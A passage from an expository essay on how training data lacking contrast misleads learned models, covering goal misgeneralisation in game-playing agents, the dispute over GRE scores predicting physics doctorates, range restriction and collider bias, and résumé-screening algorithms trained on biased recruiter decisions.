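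An experiment in the dish maze supports the first suggestion. The agent receives each object's position as a grid of zeros and ones. With one grid each for the dish and the cheese, ordinary training worked fairly well even with few distinguishing levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues added identical copies of the dish's grid, ordinary training became much more likely to fail, even though the copies contained no new information. The threshold of about 1% comes from a set-up with six copies, and would probably have been lower with one.

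In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how reliably a feature predicts the label from its availability, meaning how easily a model can extract it. They created data with one feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and another that did so 85% of the time but was 64 times larger in scale. Neural networks relied on the second feature more than the best possible classifier would, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models, like the one in the programmer example, had relatively little of it.

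Linear models can still favour a feature because it is common. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) considers data divided into groups, each with a single label and its own identifying feature. In the simplest case, the size of that feature's weight is π/(σ² + π), where π is the group's share of the data and σ² is the variation within groups. If σ² is 1, a group with 90% of the examples has a feature weight of 0.47, and a group with 10% has 0.09. If σ² is 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91. The common feature has a large advantage only when examples within a group vary a lot, as résumés do.

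These are tendencies, and it is still hard to predict which feature a particular agent will use. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a forecasting problem and tests agents from over 100 training set-ups in more than 250 changed environments each.

### From games to résumés

Correct feedback did not make up for the missing contrast in the agents' training data, and it would not do so for a résumé model either. Shah and colleagues give an example closer to résumé screening, in which an assistant scores flights with a linear model. It learns from two past bookings, in which a customer called Alice chose a non-stop night flight over flights with a stop. Weights of −1 for price, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night reproduce both choices. So do weights of 1, −5 and 2. When several flights are non-stop, the second set gives higher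 scores to expensive night flights, which is the opposite of what Alice likes. Her bookings could not rule out the second set because she never had to choose between two non-stop flights.

The CoinRun percentages cannot be applied directly to the software firm's hiring data. Armstrong and colleagues, who followed the original CoinRun set-up, trained their agent on 100,000 levels, so two per cent is 2,000 levels, and an agent can attempt each one more than once. The firm had 1,000 applicants, so the same percentage is 20 people, with one outcome each.

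An employer also can't produce the missing cases on demand. Researchers can move the coin, and the game immediately gives the correct reward. The software firm would have to hire non-programmers and wait to see how they perform, and a biased manager might write their performance reviews. The firm also has no outcomes for the people it rejected, a problem known as selective labels, which makes regret even harder to measure.

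Some résumé screeners are simple linear models, which may favor easily extracted features less strongly than the agents do. This does not apply to screeners that use large neural networks.

Words on a résumé usually have some meaning, whereas the right-hand end of a level doesn't help the agent once the coin is elsewhere. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that many of the features that mislead language models are necessary for a correct prediction, though not sufficient. After the data was balanced so that such a feature no longer correlated with the label, the models' accuracy still differed between examples with and without it, and removing the feature from their internal representations made them considerably worse. "Captured" could be such a feature. A model has to read the rest of the sentence to interpret it, because the verb is informative if an applicant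 captured a new market but means very little if they captured meeting notes.

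## Test scores and physics doctorates

The coin never moved in the original CoinRun levels, but features of real applicants are seldom that constant. More often their range is restricted, because the people an institution accepts differ less from one another than the people who applied. A dispute over physics doctorates in the United States shows how this and other selection effects can make a useful predictor look useless.

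The dispute concerns the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), standardised tests that American graduate schools have long used in admissions. The quantitative test covers high-school mathematics, the verbal test covers reading and reasoning, and a separate subject test covers undergraduate physics.

For *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups* (2019), Miller, Zwickl and colleagues asked every US physics department that awarded more than ten doctorates a year for records of students who enrolled between 2000 and 2010. Twenty-seven programmes sent data. The analysis used 24 of them, with 3,962 students in total, about 13% of everyone who started a US physics doctorate in those years.

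The researchers fitted a logistic regression. Like the model in the programmer example, it adds up weighted features, but it predicts the logarithm of the odds of finishing. The features included undergraduate grades, the three GRE scores as percentiles, gender, race, citizenship and the programme's tier (top, middle or bottom third of the sample in a national ranking). They fitted the model separately to all students, US students, US women and US men.

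Undergraduate grades were a statistically significant predictor of completion in all four groups. The quantitative score was significant for all students and for US students, but not for US women or US men on their own. The physics and verbal scores were not significant in any group. Among US students, going from the 10th to the 90th percentile of physics test takers on the physics test raised the predicted chance of finishing by about 7 percentage points. The same change on the quantitative test raised it by 12 points for women and 9 for men.

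Miller and colleagues concluded that below-average scores do not imply a below-average chance of earning a doctorate. This mattered because about a quarter of programmes advertised a minimum physics score, at around the 55th percentile. Women made up 20% of US test takers but only 11% of those above that level.

Within weeks, Michael Weissman, a physicist at the University of Illinois, posted a critique, *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* (2019). *Science Advances*, which had published the original study, printed a version of the critique with a reply in June 2020.

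### No significant effect is not the same as no effect

A predictor can miss the cut-off for significance because it is useless or because the data are too limited to show its effect. In the model for US students, the physics score had a weight of 0.005 per percentile point, with a standard error of 0.003. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.001 to 0.011, so the odds of finishing for a student at the 85th percentile could be anywhere from 5% lower to twice as high as for a student at the 21st.

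The separate results for women and men have the same weakness. The quantitative score's weight was 0.017 for US women, 0.010 for US men and 0.010 for both groups combined. It lost statistical significance in the separate groups because they were smaller (only 402 women), not because the estimates were lower.

In *The usefulness of GRE scores*, a letter to *Physics Today*, Small (2020) objects that a yes-or-no outcome such as completion hides differences that finer measures would show. Verostek, Miller and Zwickl (2021), in *Analyzing admissions metrics as predictors of graduate GPA*, later used one such measure, graduate grades, for US students from the same data. The physics GRE score predicted these grades, though less strongly than undergraduate grades did.

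Gaps in the records also weakened the results. Some students' undergraduate grades or physics scores were missing, so the researchers estimated them from other features without using the outcomes, which dilutes correlations. For example, if a quarter of the scores are random draws unrelated to the outcome, a correlation of r shrinks to 0.75r. When Verostek and colleagues used graduate grades in the estimates, the correlation of graduate grades with physics scores rose from 0.22 to 0.26, and with undergraduate grades from 0.29 to 0.37. Using the outcome this way avoids assuming that the missing scores don't predict it, though the method may look circular.

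### Two overlapping tests

The quantitative and physics scores had a correlation of 0.55 among US students. The data therefore determine their combined weight more precisely than either weight alone, so the result for each score can look weak even when their joint result is strong.

A rough check using the published figures shows that the two tests' combined weight is very unlikely to be above zero by chance. For US students, the two weights add up to 0.015. Their errors are negatively correlated (−0.42), because overestimating one weight tends to mean underestimating the other. The standard error of the sum is therefore √(0.005² + 0.003² − 2 × 0.42 × 0.005 × 0.003), or about 0.0046, which puts the combined weight 3.2 standard errors above zero. For all students, the same calculation gives about 4.4 standard errors.

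Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2020) replied in *Response to comment on “Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access”* that the overlap was too small to matter. They calculated variance inflation factors, which measure how much a feature's overlap with the others increases the squared standard error of its weight. Among US students, the factors were 1.56 for the quantitative score and 1.71 for the physics score, far below the value of 10 at which statisticians usually worry. The overlap Increased the standard errors by 25% and 31%, respectively.

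That is a fair answer to the claim that the individual weights were badly estimated. But a department considering dropping both tests needs to know what they predict together, and the reply's own figures support Weissman on this. Miller and colleagues compared several models on a scale where lower is better and a difference of 6 or more is substantial. For all students, the model got worse by 0.3 without the physics score, by 4.1 without the quantitative score, and by 7.6 without all three GRE scores. Each test could partly replace the other, so neither looked essential. The exception was US women, for whom the model with undergraduate grades alone did best.

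The reply also acknowledges that the error bars in the original graph did not account for correlations among the estimates. Accounting for these correlations makes the bars about a third as wide.

### A narrower range of scores

Suppose that a test score has a correlation of ρ with later success among all applicants, and that a department admits people on this score alone. Let u be the standard deviation of the scores among those admitted, divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. If success rises with the score in a straight line, with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation among those admitted is

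r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

If the variance of success among applicants is set to 1, the score accounts for ρ² of it and other factors account for 1 − ρ². Selection shrinks the score's part to ρ²u² but leaves the rest unchanged, so the score explains a smaller share of the remaining variance. With ρ = 0.5 and u = 0.5, r is about 0.28. A researcher who knows u can calculate ρ from r. In the limiting case of a constant feature, u = 0 and the formula gives r = 0 whether ρ was 0.1 or 0.9, so ρ cannot be recovered.

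*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) points out that this kind of selection lowers the correlation but not the slope, so each extra point on the test still brings the same average gain. Miller and colleagues reported regression weights, so a restricted range would not by itself have made their results smaller, but it would have made them less certain. Halving the standard deviation of a score doubles the standard error of its weight, so 4,000 students then provide about as much information as 1,000 would with the full range.

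On the physics test, the middle half of the sample spanned 43 percentile points, compared with 49 for everyone who took the GRE and planned to study physics. On the quantitative test, it spanned only 10 points, compared with 22. Miller and colleagues are right that the physics score kept most of its range and that other prospective physicists are the proper comparison. But they describe the quantitative range as about two-thirds of the full one, when by their own figures it is less than half.

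Verostek and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 between the quantitative score and completion among US students. If departments had selected on that score alone, the formula would raise the correlation to about 0.30. But departments also considered other factors, some of which the researchers had no record of.

### Applicants with strong letters

Selection on several criteria can hide an effect even when the range of scores barely changes. Suppose applicants fall into four equal groups, one for each combination of high or low test scores and strong or weak letters of recommendation. The chance of success is 0.5 for people with neither strength, and each strength adds 0.2. The department admits anyone with at least one strength.

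| Test score | Letters | Chance of success | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | 0.9 | Yes |
| High | Weak | 0.7 | Yes |
| Low | Strong | 0.7 | Yes |
| Low | Weak | 0.5 | No |

Among all applicants, those with high scores succeed 80% of the time and those with low scores 60%, so the test makes a difference of 20 percentage points. Now suppose a researcher has records of only the admitted students, and the records don't include the letters. Among these students, those with high scores still succeed 80% of the time, but those with low scores succeed 70%, so the apparent effect of the test falls to 10 percentage points.

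This is collider bias, which comes from selecting people on two features at once. Test scores and letters were unrelated among the applicants, but among those admitted, all the low scorers had strong letters and only half of the high scorers did. The low scorers' letters offset part of the disadvantage of their test scores. If the researcher had recorded the letters, comparing high and low scorers with strong letters (0.9 against 0.7) would have given the correct answer.

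The bias grows with the importance of the unrecorded criterion. If strong letters added twice as much to the chance of success as high scores did, the test would appear to have no effect, and if they added more, high scores would appear to do harm. Weissman (2021), in *Invalid Methods of Causal Inference in Physics Education Research*, gives a medical example of such a reversal. Among babies with a low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked are more likely to survive, although smoking does not protect them. A non-smoker's small baby is more likely to be small from another cause, such as disease, and some of these causes are more dangerous than smoking.

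Correcting for restricted range removes little of this collider bias. In the letters example, the standard deviation of the test falls only from 0.50 to 0.47, so u is 0.94. The correlation between test and success falls from 0.22 to 0.11, and the correction raises it only to 0.12. The nearly full range of the physics scores therefore doesn't rule out collider bias. The physics data did not include letters or research experience, both of which could affect who gets in and who finishes.

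### Did programme tier hide the effect?

Weissman objects that the tier feature makes this bias worse, because a student's scores and letters also affect which programme they enter. In the example, suppose that a top department admits everyone with both strengths, a second department admits everyone with only one, and neither department affects success. In the second department, high and low scorers both succeed 70% of the time. Everyone in the top department has a high score, so there are no low scorers to compare them with. A model that includes the department therefore gives the test a weight of zero and attributes the whole difference between 90% and 70% success to the top department.

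Miller and colleagues found that programme tier was the strongest and most consistent predictor of completion. They said they could not tell whether higher-ranked programmes chose students who were more likely to finish or gave their students better support.

In the reply, they tested the objection by removing tier from the model. The weight of the physics score was then 0.0058, close to the original 0.005, and they concluded that collider bias was minimal. But the new model measured each student's score relative to the average in that student's own programme, so it still compared students only with others admitted by the same department, a finer grouping than three tiers. Such a model can't show whether grouping students by where they were admitted hides the effect of the test.

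Verostek and colleagues later left out tier without that adjustment. All three effects grew:

| Change in predicted chance of finishing, 25th to 75th percentile | With tier | Without tier |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate grades | 3.6 points | 6.0 points |
| Quantitative GRE | 2.1 points | 3.4 points |
| Physics GRE | 3.1 points | 3.7 points |

They called the results consistent with the earlier ones, since grades remained the strongest predictor and neither GRE effect was significant (p = 0.07 and 0.08). Weissman takes the growth as a measure of collider bias. It is in the direction he predicted, but leaving out tier could also explain it. If higher-ranked programmes help students finish, a model without tier attributes that help to the students' scores. The later analysis also used a different type of model and fewer programmes, so the table cannot show how much of the growth is due to collider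 bias.

Taken together, the GRE scores modestly predicted completion among admitted students, so it goes too far to say that they fail to predict it. Nobody knows how well they would have predicted completion among applicants whom every programme rejected.

Weissman (2020), in *The usefulness of GRE scores*, proposed an experiment that would randomly assign volunteer departments to use or ignore the scores, ideally switching after a year. Miller and colleagues replied that relying on volunteers would introduce other biases and that the effort would be better spent on mentoring students. Volunteer departments might be unusual, which would limit how far the results apply to other departments, but random assignment would still make the comparison among them fair. The experiment would also provide data on how some students perform whom a department would otherwise have rejected because of their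 scores.

A test can predict success and still be unfair to a group. In Verostek and colleagues' sample, the median US woman scored at the 35th percentile on the physics test and the median US man at the 57th, yet women and men earned practically the same graduate grades. This is a reason to doubt a fixed minimum score, even if the test has some predictive value.

### When hiring researchers corrected too much

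Psychologists who study hiring measure a selection method's validity, the correlation between people's scores on it and their later job performance. For decades, they have corrected these correlations for restricted range. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argue that the corrections were often much too large, including in some of their own earlier research.

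The problem comes from combining two kinds of study. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and later compare the scores with the performance of those hired. In a concurrent study, they test people who already work for the employer. Normally, only predictive studies provide the spread of scores among applicants, which is needed to calculate u. Researchers who pooled many studies took u from the few that reported it and applied it to all of them.

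But employees in a concurrent study were usually hired by another method, such as an interview, so selection narrowed the range of their test scores only indirectly. Suppose an employer hires the top half of its applicants. If it ranks them by the test itself, u is 0.60. If it ranks them by an interview that correlates 0.5 with the test, u is √(1 − 0.5² × (1 − 0.60²)), or about 0.92. An observed validity of 0.25 becomes about 0.40 after correction in the first case and 0.27 in the second. Sackett and colleagues found no correlations between selection methods much above 0.5, so they expect u to be at least 0.9 in most concurrent studies.

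Their revised validity figures for many methods are 0.10 to 0.20 lower than the earlier ones. Most of the methods that used to rank high still do, but structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions, now rank first.

Oh, Le and Roth objected in 2023 that the restriction in concurrent studies can be substantial. In their commentary, Oh, Mendoza and Le give an average u of about 0.7 for cognitive ability tests, compared with about 0.9 for personality tests. They also cite earlier reviews in which predictive and concurrent studies found similar validities, which would be surprising if one kind had a much narrower range of scores. When applicants' scores are missing, they would estimate the spread from national data on applicants, reduced by about 10%, instead of assuming no restriction.

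The average of 0.7 helps only if the studies behind it are typical of the rest, which Sackett and colleagues dispute. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), their reply to Oh, Le and Roth, they support correction whenever the necessary information exists. They consider settings with strong restriction uncommon and expect that leaving out the correction usually makes validity estimates only slightly too low.

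That last expectation can be wrong. Oh, Mendoza and Le warn that even a u of 0.9 or more can call for a substantial correction. In the example with the letters, u was 0.94, but selection had cut the correlation in half. An employer that had kept every applicant's test score could calculate u exactly but would still get the wrong answer unless it had also kept the letters.

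## A résumé-screening experiment that relied on inconsistent recruiters

An employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done, but recruiters are not perfectly consistent. One who normally rejects applicants from little-known colleges may let one through when in a good mood, and the employer then sees how someone it would usually reject does. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that an algorithm can learn enough from these inconsistent decisions to become less biased than the recruiters whose decisions it was trained on. The paper combines a mathematical model with a field experiment on applicants for software engineering jobs.

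### A biased recruiter and two candidates

In the model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses which of two candidates to interview. One belongs to a type that passes the interview with probability p1, and the other to a type that passes with a lower probability, p0. The recruiter earns a reward r if the chosen candidate passes, but also gets a private satisfaction b from choosing the worse type, for example out of prejudice. There is also a random influence η, such as the weather or a football result, which averages zero but sometimes tips the decision. The recruiter picks the better candidate when

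r·p1 + η > r·p0 + b

and q is the probability that this happens. Cowgill mostly considers recruiters who choose the better candidate no more than half the time.

Suppose p1 = 0.6, p0 = 0.3, r = 1 and b = 0.5. The better candidate's advantage is worth 0.3, so η has to exceed 0.2 to overcome the bias. Without randomness, q = 0. If η follows a bell curve, q is about 0.3 when the standard deviation is 0.4 and about 0.4 when it is 0.8, so the more erratic of two equally prejudiced recruiters makes the right choice more often.

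An engineer then trains an algorithm on the firm's records. The label is 1 for everyone who received an offer and 0 for everyone else. The records don't show whom the recruiter interviewed, so a candidate who never got an interview looks the same as one who failed it. In these data the better type receives offers at a rate of q·p1 and the worse type at a rate of (1 − q)·p0. The algorithm always picks the type with the higher rate.

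| q | Better type's recorded success | Worse type's recorded success | Algorithm picks | Recruiter's picks who pass | Algorithm's picks who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | Worse | 30% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.21 | Worse | 39% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.18 | Better | 42% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 | Better | 45% | 60% |

If the recruiter is biased and perfectly consistent, the better type never succeeds in the data and the algorithm copies the recruiter exactly. If the recruiter is slightly inconsistent, as at q = 0.3, the algorithm does worse than the recruiter. It still prefers the worse type, so the firm loses the 30% of decisions that the recruiter got right by accident. The algorithm reverses the recruiter's preference only when q exceeds p0/(p0 + p1), which is one third in this example.

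The threshold is lower when the types differ more. The recruiter would have to choose the better type in only 10% of cases if the types passed 90% and 10% of the time, but in about 45% of cases if they passed 60% and 50% of the time. Cowgill concludes that a small amount of noise is enough to correct large biases. That is true of biases that hide a large difference in quality, but a stronger prejudice against the same candidates takes more noise to correct. Raising b from 0.5 to 0.8 leaves the threshold at one third but increases the standard deviation of η needed to reach it from about 0.46 to 1.16.

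Even above the threshold, the algorithm underrates the better type. At q = 0.4, the better type's recorded success is 1.33 times that of the worse type, although it is twice as likely to pass. The ratio is correct only at q = 0.5, when the recruiter in effect tosses a coin. The error doesn't matter in a choice between two types, but real algorithms add up many features, so a weak candidate of the favoured type could outrank a stronger one because of a few impressive words elsewhere on the résumé.

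### Why the most misleading records fit best

An engineer who judged these datasets by how well the algorithm fits them would probably choose the worst one. Suppose each type makes up half the rows, as in the proofs of *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019), an earlier version of the theory. At q = 0, the algorithm's mean squared error is 0.105, because it perfectly predicts all of the better type's "failures". At q = 0.4, where it makes the right choice, the error is 0.165. Testing on held-out rows would give the same figures, because those rows contain the same false failures.

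Cowgill infers that engineers who avoid poorly fitting data will also avoid the settings where machine learning could reduce bias the most. But poorly fitting data isn't always useful. At q = 0.3, for example, the error is 0.157, almost as high as at q = 0.4, and the algorithm still makes the wrong choice.

Under the model, experts' decisions may also make poor training data. If experienced recruiters are more consistent than novices but just as biased, their records contain fewer of the accidents that an algorithm could learn from. A firm might well choose those records because they are consistent, even though that consistency makes them less informative.

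### Overriding the recruiters at random

The field experiment took place at a large multinational company hiring software engineers in one location. The company had trained its algorithm on several hundred thousand applications from the previous four years, with over a million features for each. These covered education, work experience, listed skills and how often each word appeared, including verbs such as "served" and "directed". As in the model, the label was whether the applicant had received an offer, so the company counted people it had never interviewed as failures.

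Over roughly a year, the algorithm scored about 40,000 new applications and flagged about 800 people whose estimated chance of an offer was at least 10%. Half of them, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, and recruiters decided whether to interview the other half. The interviewers and candidates did not know about the experiment, and the company's database made it look as if a recruiter had chosen every interviewee.

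Recruiters chose to interview about half of the flagged candidates left to them. Automatic interviews raised this share by about 30 percentage points, and most of those still not interviewed had already withdrawn. The experiment is therefore about the 30% whom the algorithm liked and the recruiters would have rejected. They couldn't be identified individually in the automatic group, but comparing the two groups gives their pass rate. If 30 more interviews per 100 candidates produce about 11 more offers, then 11/30, or 37%, of the extra candidates passed. Cowgill reports the same figure.

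These candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer than candidates whom both the algorithm and the recruiters chose. They were also more likely to accept an offer, by 18% according to the abstract and about 15% according to the results section. They were 12% less likely to show signs of having a competing offer when they negotiated. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted per day. This measure is crude, but colleagues had to review all new code, and the company did not reward employees for the number of lines.

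The sample behind these results is much smaller than 40,000. Thirty per cent of the roughly 400 people in the automatic group is about 120, of whom about 45 would have received offers and about 40 accepted. Cowgill does not make clear whether the 14% is relative or in percentage points, so the comparison group's pass rate could be about 32% or 23%. If roughly 15% of the people left to the recruiters received offers, the standard error of the 37% is about 9 percentage points. The algorithm clearly found some good engineers whom the recruiters would have missed, but it is much less certain that these engineers were better than those both would have chosen.

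The algorithm in this experiment could grant interviews but not take them away, so the experiment didn't test what the company would have lost if the algorithm had rejected people the recruiters liked. It therefore can't show what would have happened if the company had replaced its recruiters with the algorithm. It also provides no outcomes for applicants whom both rejected. If the recruiters had consistently turned down some kind of capable applicant, the algorithm would probably have given those people low scores too, which would have kept them out of the experiment.

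Cowgill points out that whether such an algorithm helps a group of applicants depends on how recruiters would have treated them, which the algorithm's weights do not show. Suppose recruiters interview 2% of applicants without experience, while the algorithm interviews 5% of them and 10% of everyone else. The algorithm penalises inexperience, but inexperienced applicants are still better off with it than with the recruiters. By the same reasoning, the penalty that Amazon's models gave the word "women's" does not show whether women would have done better or worse with Amazon's recruiters.

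### Did inconsistency cause the gains?

In the abstract, Cowgill attributes the results to candidates whom recruiters had judged in a "noisy, biased way" in the training data. These candidates included people from less prestigious colleges and people without referrals or previous experience. Cowgill adds in the introduction that the strongest effects came from candidates who had been unlikely to get an interview but whom recruiters had treated inconsistently.

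The model predicts this, but the paper does not back it up. In the March 2020 draft, the "Role of Noise" section and the section on differences between groups of candidates are both empty. Elsewhere, the draft has "X%" in place of the comparison groups' pass rates. An older academic CV (Cowgill, 2023) still listed the study as a working paper, but a more recent one (Cowgill, 2026) does not include it among selected publications, papers under review or work in progress.

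The gains could also have come from the algorithm's consistency alone, which is possible under the model. Suppose the recruiter has no prejudice but picks the better type only 80% of the time because of distraction. The recorded success rates are then 0.48 and 0.06, the algorithm always picks the better type, and the pass rate rises from 54% to 60%. The algorithm would have made the same choice if the recruiter had been perfectly consistent. A firm that saw only the higher pass rate could not tell this case from one in which accidents had revealed an undervalued group.

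Cowgill also found that a simple linear model with a few features recovered 70% to 90% of the productivity benefit, so recruiters seem to have misjudged how much a few things mattered. They may have done so either from prejudice or because they applied sensible standards inconsistently.

Cowgill randomised who got an interview, which is good evidence about the algorithm's effect, but didn't vary the inconsistency in the training data, so inconsistency remains a plausible but untested explanation. The company could have tested it by sorting its old records by how consistently recruiters had treated similar applicants, training a separate algorithm on the consistent and inconsistent records, and comparing whom the two algorithms chose. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test in the CoinRun experiments, where they changed how often the coin moved and saw the agents' behaviour change.

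### When a recruiter's exceptions are not accidents

The model explicitly assumes that the random influence on a recruiter is unrelated to the candidate's quality. Cowgill adds that if this is false, an algorithm may still reduce bias, but for some other reason.

The assumption that recruiters make exceptions arbitrarily could be false. A recruiter who makes an exception for someone from an unknown college may have looked at the person's code online or asked a friend who worked with them. In the records, such an exception looks the same as a whim. But the people who get through for such reasons are better than others with similar résumés, so the algorithm will overestimate the rest.

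Suppose that candidates from familiar colleges pass 30% of the time and candidates from unfamiliar ones 28%. The recruiter chooses the unfamiliar candidate in 30% of decisions. This looks inconsistent but reflects skill, because the recruiter does it only after finding strong evidence of ability, and 80% of these candidates pass. The recorded success rates are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for unfamiliar colleges and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for familiar ones. So the algorithm interviews only people from unfamiliar colleges, and the pass rate falls from 45% under the recruiter to 28%.

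The experiment provides some indirect evidence that the recruiters had little private knowledge of the candidates. In the half of the sample with automatic interviews, recruiters rated the candidates before the interviews. If they had noticed something useful that the algorithm missed, their ratings should have improved on its predictions. The ratings predicted who would pass when Cowgill used them alone, but they added nothing once he included the algorithm's score.

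It is weak support for the assumption, though. The recruiters knew that the algorithm had recommended these people, which clearly influenced them. They agreed with it on 85% of the applications that candidates had not withdrawn, compared with 60% when they did not know its choice. All the candidates had also scored above the algorithm's cut-off, so the ratings do not show what recruiters knew about unusual applicants with low scores. And the assumption concerns recruiters' decisions over the previous four years, when they may have looked more closely at the people they made exceptions for.

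Cowgill points out that the noise in the model can come from differences between recruiters as well as from one recruiter's moods. Randomly assigning applications to recruiters would help less than it seems to. Strict and lenient recruiters would receive equally good applicants on average, but a strict recruiter could still pick the best of them, so the people who get interviews would not be a random sample.

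The interviewers may also be biased. Cowgill extends the model to cases where the firm undervalues the better type's successes. In the example with pass rates of 0.6 and 0.3, if interviewers wrongly fail half of the better candidates who deserve to pass, the two types look equally good even at q = 0.5, and no amount of inconsistency in choosing whom to interview will make the algorithm rank the better type higher. The experiment is exposed to this bias because passing the company's interviews was both the algorithm's target and the main measure of its success. The productivity figures are less exposed, but they cover only people who passed.

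### Counting only the people who got an interview

The threshold of one third in Cowgill's model comes from recording untested people as failures. If the firm had recorded whom it interviewed and trained the algorithm only on those people, the two types would have had success rates of 0.6 and 0.3 at any q above zero. Even at q = 0.02, a thousand decisions would include about 20 interviews with the better type, and about 12 of those candidates would pass. The sample would be small, but it would correctly favor the better type.

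Recording outcomes better no longer helps at q = 0, because the firm has interviewed nobody of the better type. Type doesn't vary among the people with real outcomes, so their records can't show how the better type would have done. When q is between zero and one third, the records do contain the necessary variation, but the false failures hide it. The algorithm makes the same mistake in both cases, but missing variation causes it only at q = 0.

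Leaving out the untested people is also risky when recruiters know things that aren't in the records. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that bias against a group can then make an algorithm favour that group. They assume that a manager predicts each applicant's performance well, partly from unrecorded information, but sets a higher bar for one group. Fewer members of that group get in, and those who do are unusually good in ways that aren't recorded, so the algorithm attributes their success to their group membership.

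For example, take two groups of 300 applicants with identical résumés. In each group, 100 people have a 20% chance of passing the interview, 100 have a 50% chance and 100 have an 80% chance. The recruiter can tell which applicants are which after a phone call, but nobody records what was said. In group A the recruiter interviews everyone with at least a 50% chance, but in group B only those with an 80% chance.

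| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 300 | 300 |
| Interviewed | 200 | 100 |
| Passed | 130 | 80 |
| Passes as a share of interviews | 65% | 80% |
| Passes as a share of applicants | 43% | 27% |

The groups are equally good, since half of each would pass. An algorithm trained only on the people interviewed would prefer group B, the one the recruiter discriminated against. An algorithm that also counts everyone who wasn't interviewed as a failure would prefer group A. Rambachan and Roth prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. A stricter bar for a group raises its predictions when the algorithm trains only on interviewed people, and lowers them when it counts the rest as failures. A stricter bar also lowers predictions if the label is whether the recruiter chose the person.

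The algorithm favours group B, but its predictions for that group are less accurate. The 80% for group B is further from the true 50% than the 65% for group A, so a firm that interviewed everyone in group B would be disappointed.

The reversal also depends on the manager using the hidden information to find the best people. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who hired only women with worse interviews, which had the opposite effect on women's later scores. If a recruiter's exceptions are random, as Cowgill assumes, the people interviewed represent their type fairly and there is no reversal. Real recruiters probably make some exceptions at random and others using hidden information. Rambachan and Roth show that adding some independent random error to the manager's predictions does not change the direction of their result, provided the error's distribution meets a technical condition.

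The researchers also tested the result on records of more than 350,000 searches by New York police between 2008 and 2013, where the question was whether a search would find contraband. They discarded some searches to simulate different degrees of bias against Black people, and treated the officers' stated reasons as the hidden information. As the simulated bias increased, an algorithm trained on the remaining searches rated fewer Black people as high-risk, while algorithms trained on the other two labels rated more of them as high-risk. This shows that the result holds with messy data and a simple statistical model. But the researchers used their own theory's rule to choose which searches to keep, so the simulation is not evidence that police officers or recruiters follow that rule.

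Leaving group membership out of the data changes nothing if the other features reveal the group perfectly. If they reveal it only partly, leaving it out can shift the result in either direction. Résumés usually reveal it partly, as Parasurama and Sedoc showed when they tried to remove signs of gender.

The reversal does not explain the results of Cowgill's experiment, because the company counted untested applicants as failures. With that label, both models predict that a strong and consistent bias against a group will lower its scores. The models differ mainly in how they treat the applicants recruiters choose from the group despite that bias. Cowgill treats them as close to a representative sample of an undervalued group, while Rambachan and Roth treat them as its best members.

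Either way, these exceptions end when an algorithm takes over from the recruiters. In the example with q = 0.4, the algorithm interviews only the better type, so the next version's training data will contain no new outcomes for the other type. If those candidates improve, perhaps because their colleges start teaching more programming, the firm will not find out. Cowgill recognises this problem and describes accidental variation as inefficient and poorly targeted even while it lasts. A firm that wants to keep learning has to interview some candidates it is unsure about on purpose, which is known as exploration.

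## An interview algorithm that seeks out unfamiliar applicants

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) used past applications to a Fortune 500 company to test an algorithm that explores deliberately. It gives applicants extra credit when the data contain little information about people like them. Ordinary prediction "works if you think history is complete", Danielle Li told Axios in *When robots are recruiters*.

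### A bonus for uncertainty

Suppose a firm has interviewed 400 economics graduates and hired 30% of them. It has also interviewed four theatre graduates and hired one, or 25%. A model that ranks applicants by their predicted chance of being hired puts the economics graduates first, and if the firm has few interview slots, it may never interview another theatre graduate.

The theatre graduates' 25% is much less reliable than the economists' 30%. The standard error of a rate p based on n interviews is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.02 for the economists and 0.22 for the theatre graduates. An upper confidence bound is the estimate plus some multiple of its standard error. With a multiple of one, the bound is 0.32 for the economists and 0.47 for the theatre graduates, so a theatre graduate gets the next interview.

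If theatre graduates do pass 25% of the time, the firm loses about two hires. It interviews 32 more of them and hires eight, where the same number of interviews with economists would have produced about ten hires. By then, the theatre graduates' standard error has shrunk enough that the economists rank higher again. If theatre graduates instead pass 50% of the time, the firm finds out and makes 20 more hires from every 100 later interviews than it would have made with economists.

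Computer scientists call this a contextual bandit problem, after the gambler who has to choose between slot machines with unknown odds. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) used upper confidence bounds to choose stories for Yahoo's front page. A simpler method shows random stories to a small share of readers, but it shows them stories whose appeal is already well known as often as new ones. An employer loses much more by exploring than a website does, because a wrong guess takes up several hours of staff time rather than losing a click.

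### When a feature has never varied

A résumé has many features, so the hiring algorithm calculates one bonus from all of them:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × √((x − x̄)′ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

Here x is the applicant's list of features, x̄ is the average list, and V measures how much the features varied, separately and together, in the training data. The bonus is large for people who differ from the average in features that have varied little. With a single yes-or-no feature, V is n × p × (1 − p), where p is now the share of people who have the feature. For the 404 graduates, V is about 4, and the square root is 0.50 for a theatre graduate and 0.005 for an economist. The score can exceed 1, but this doesn't matter because it is only used for ranking.

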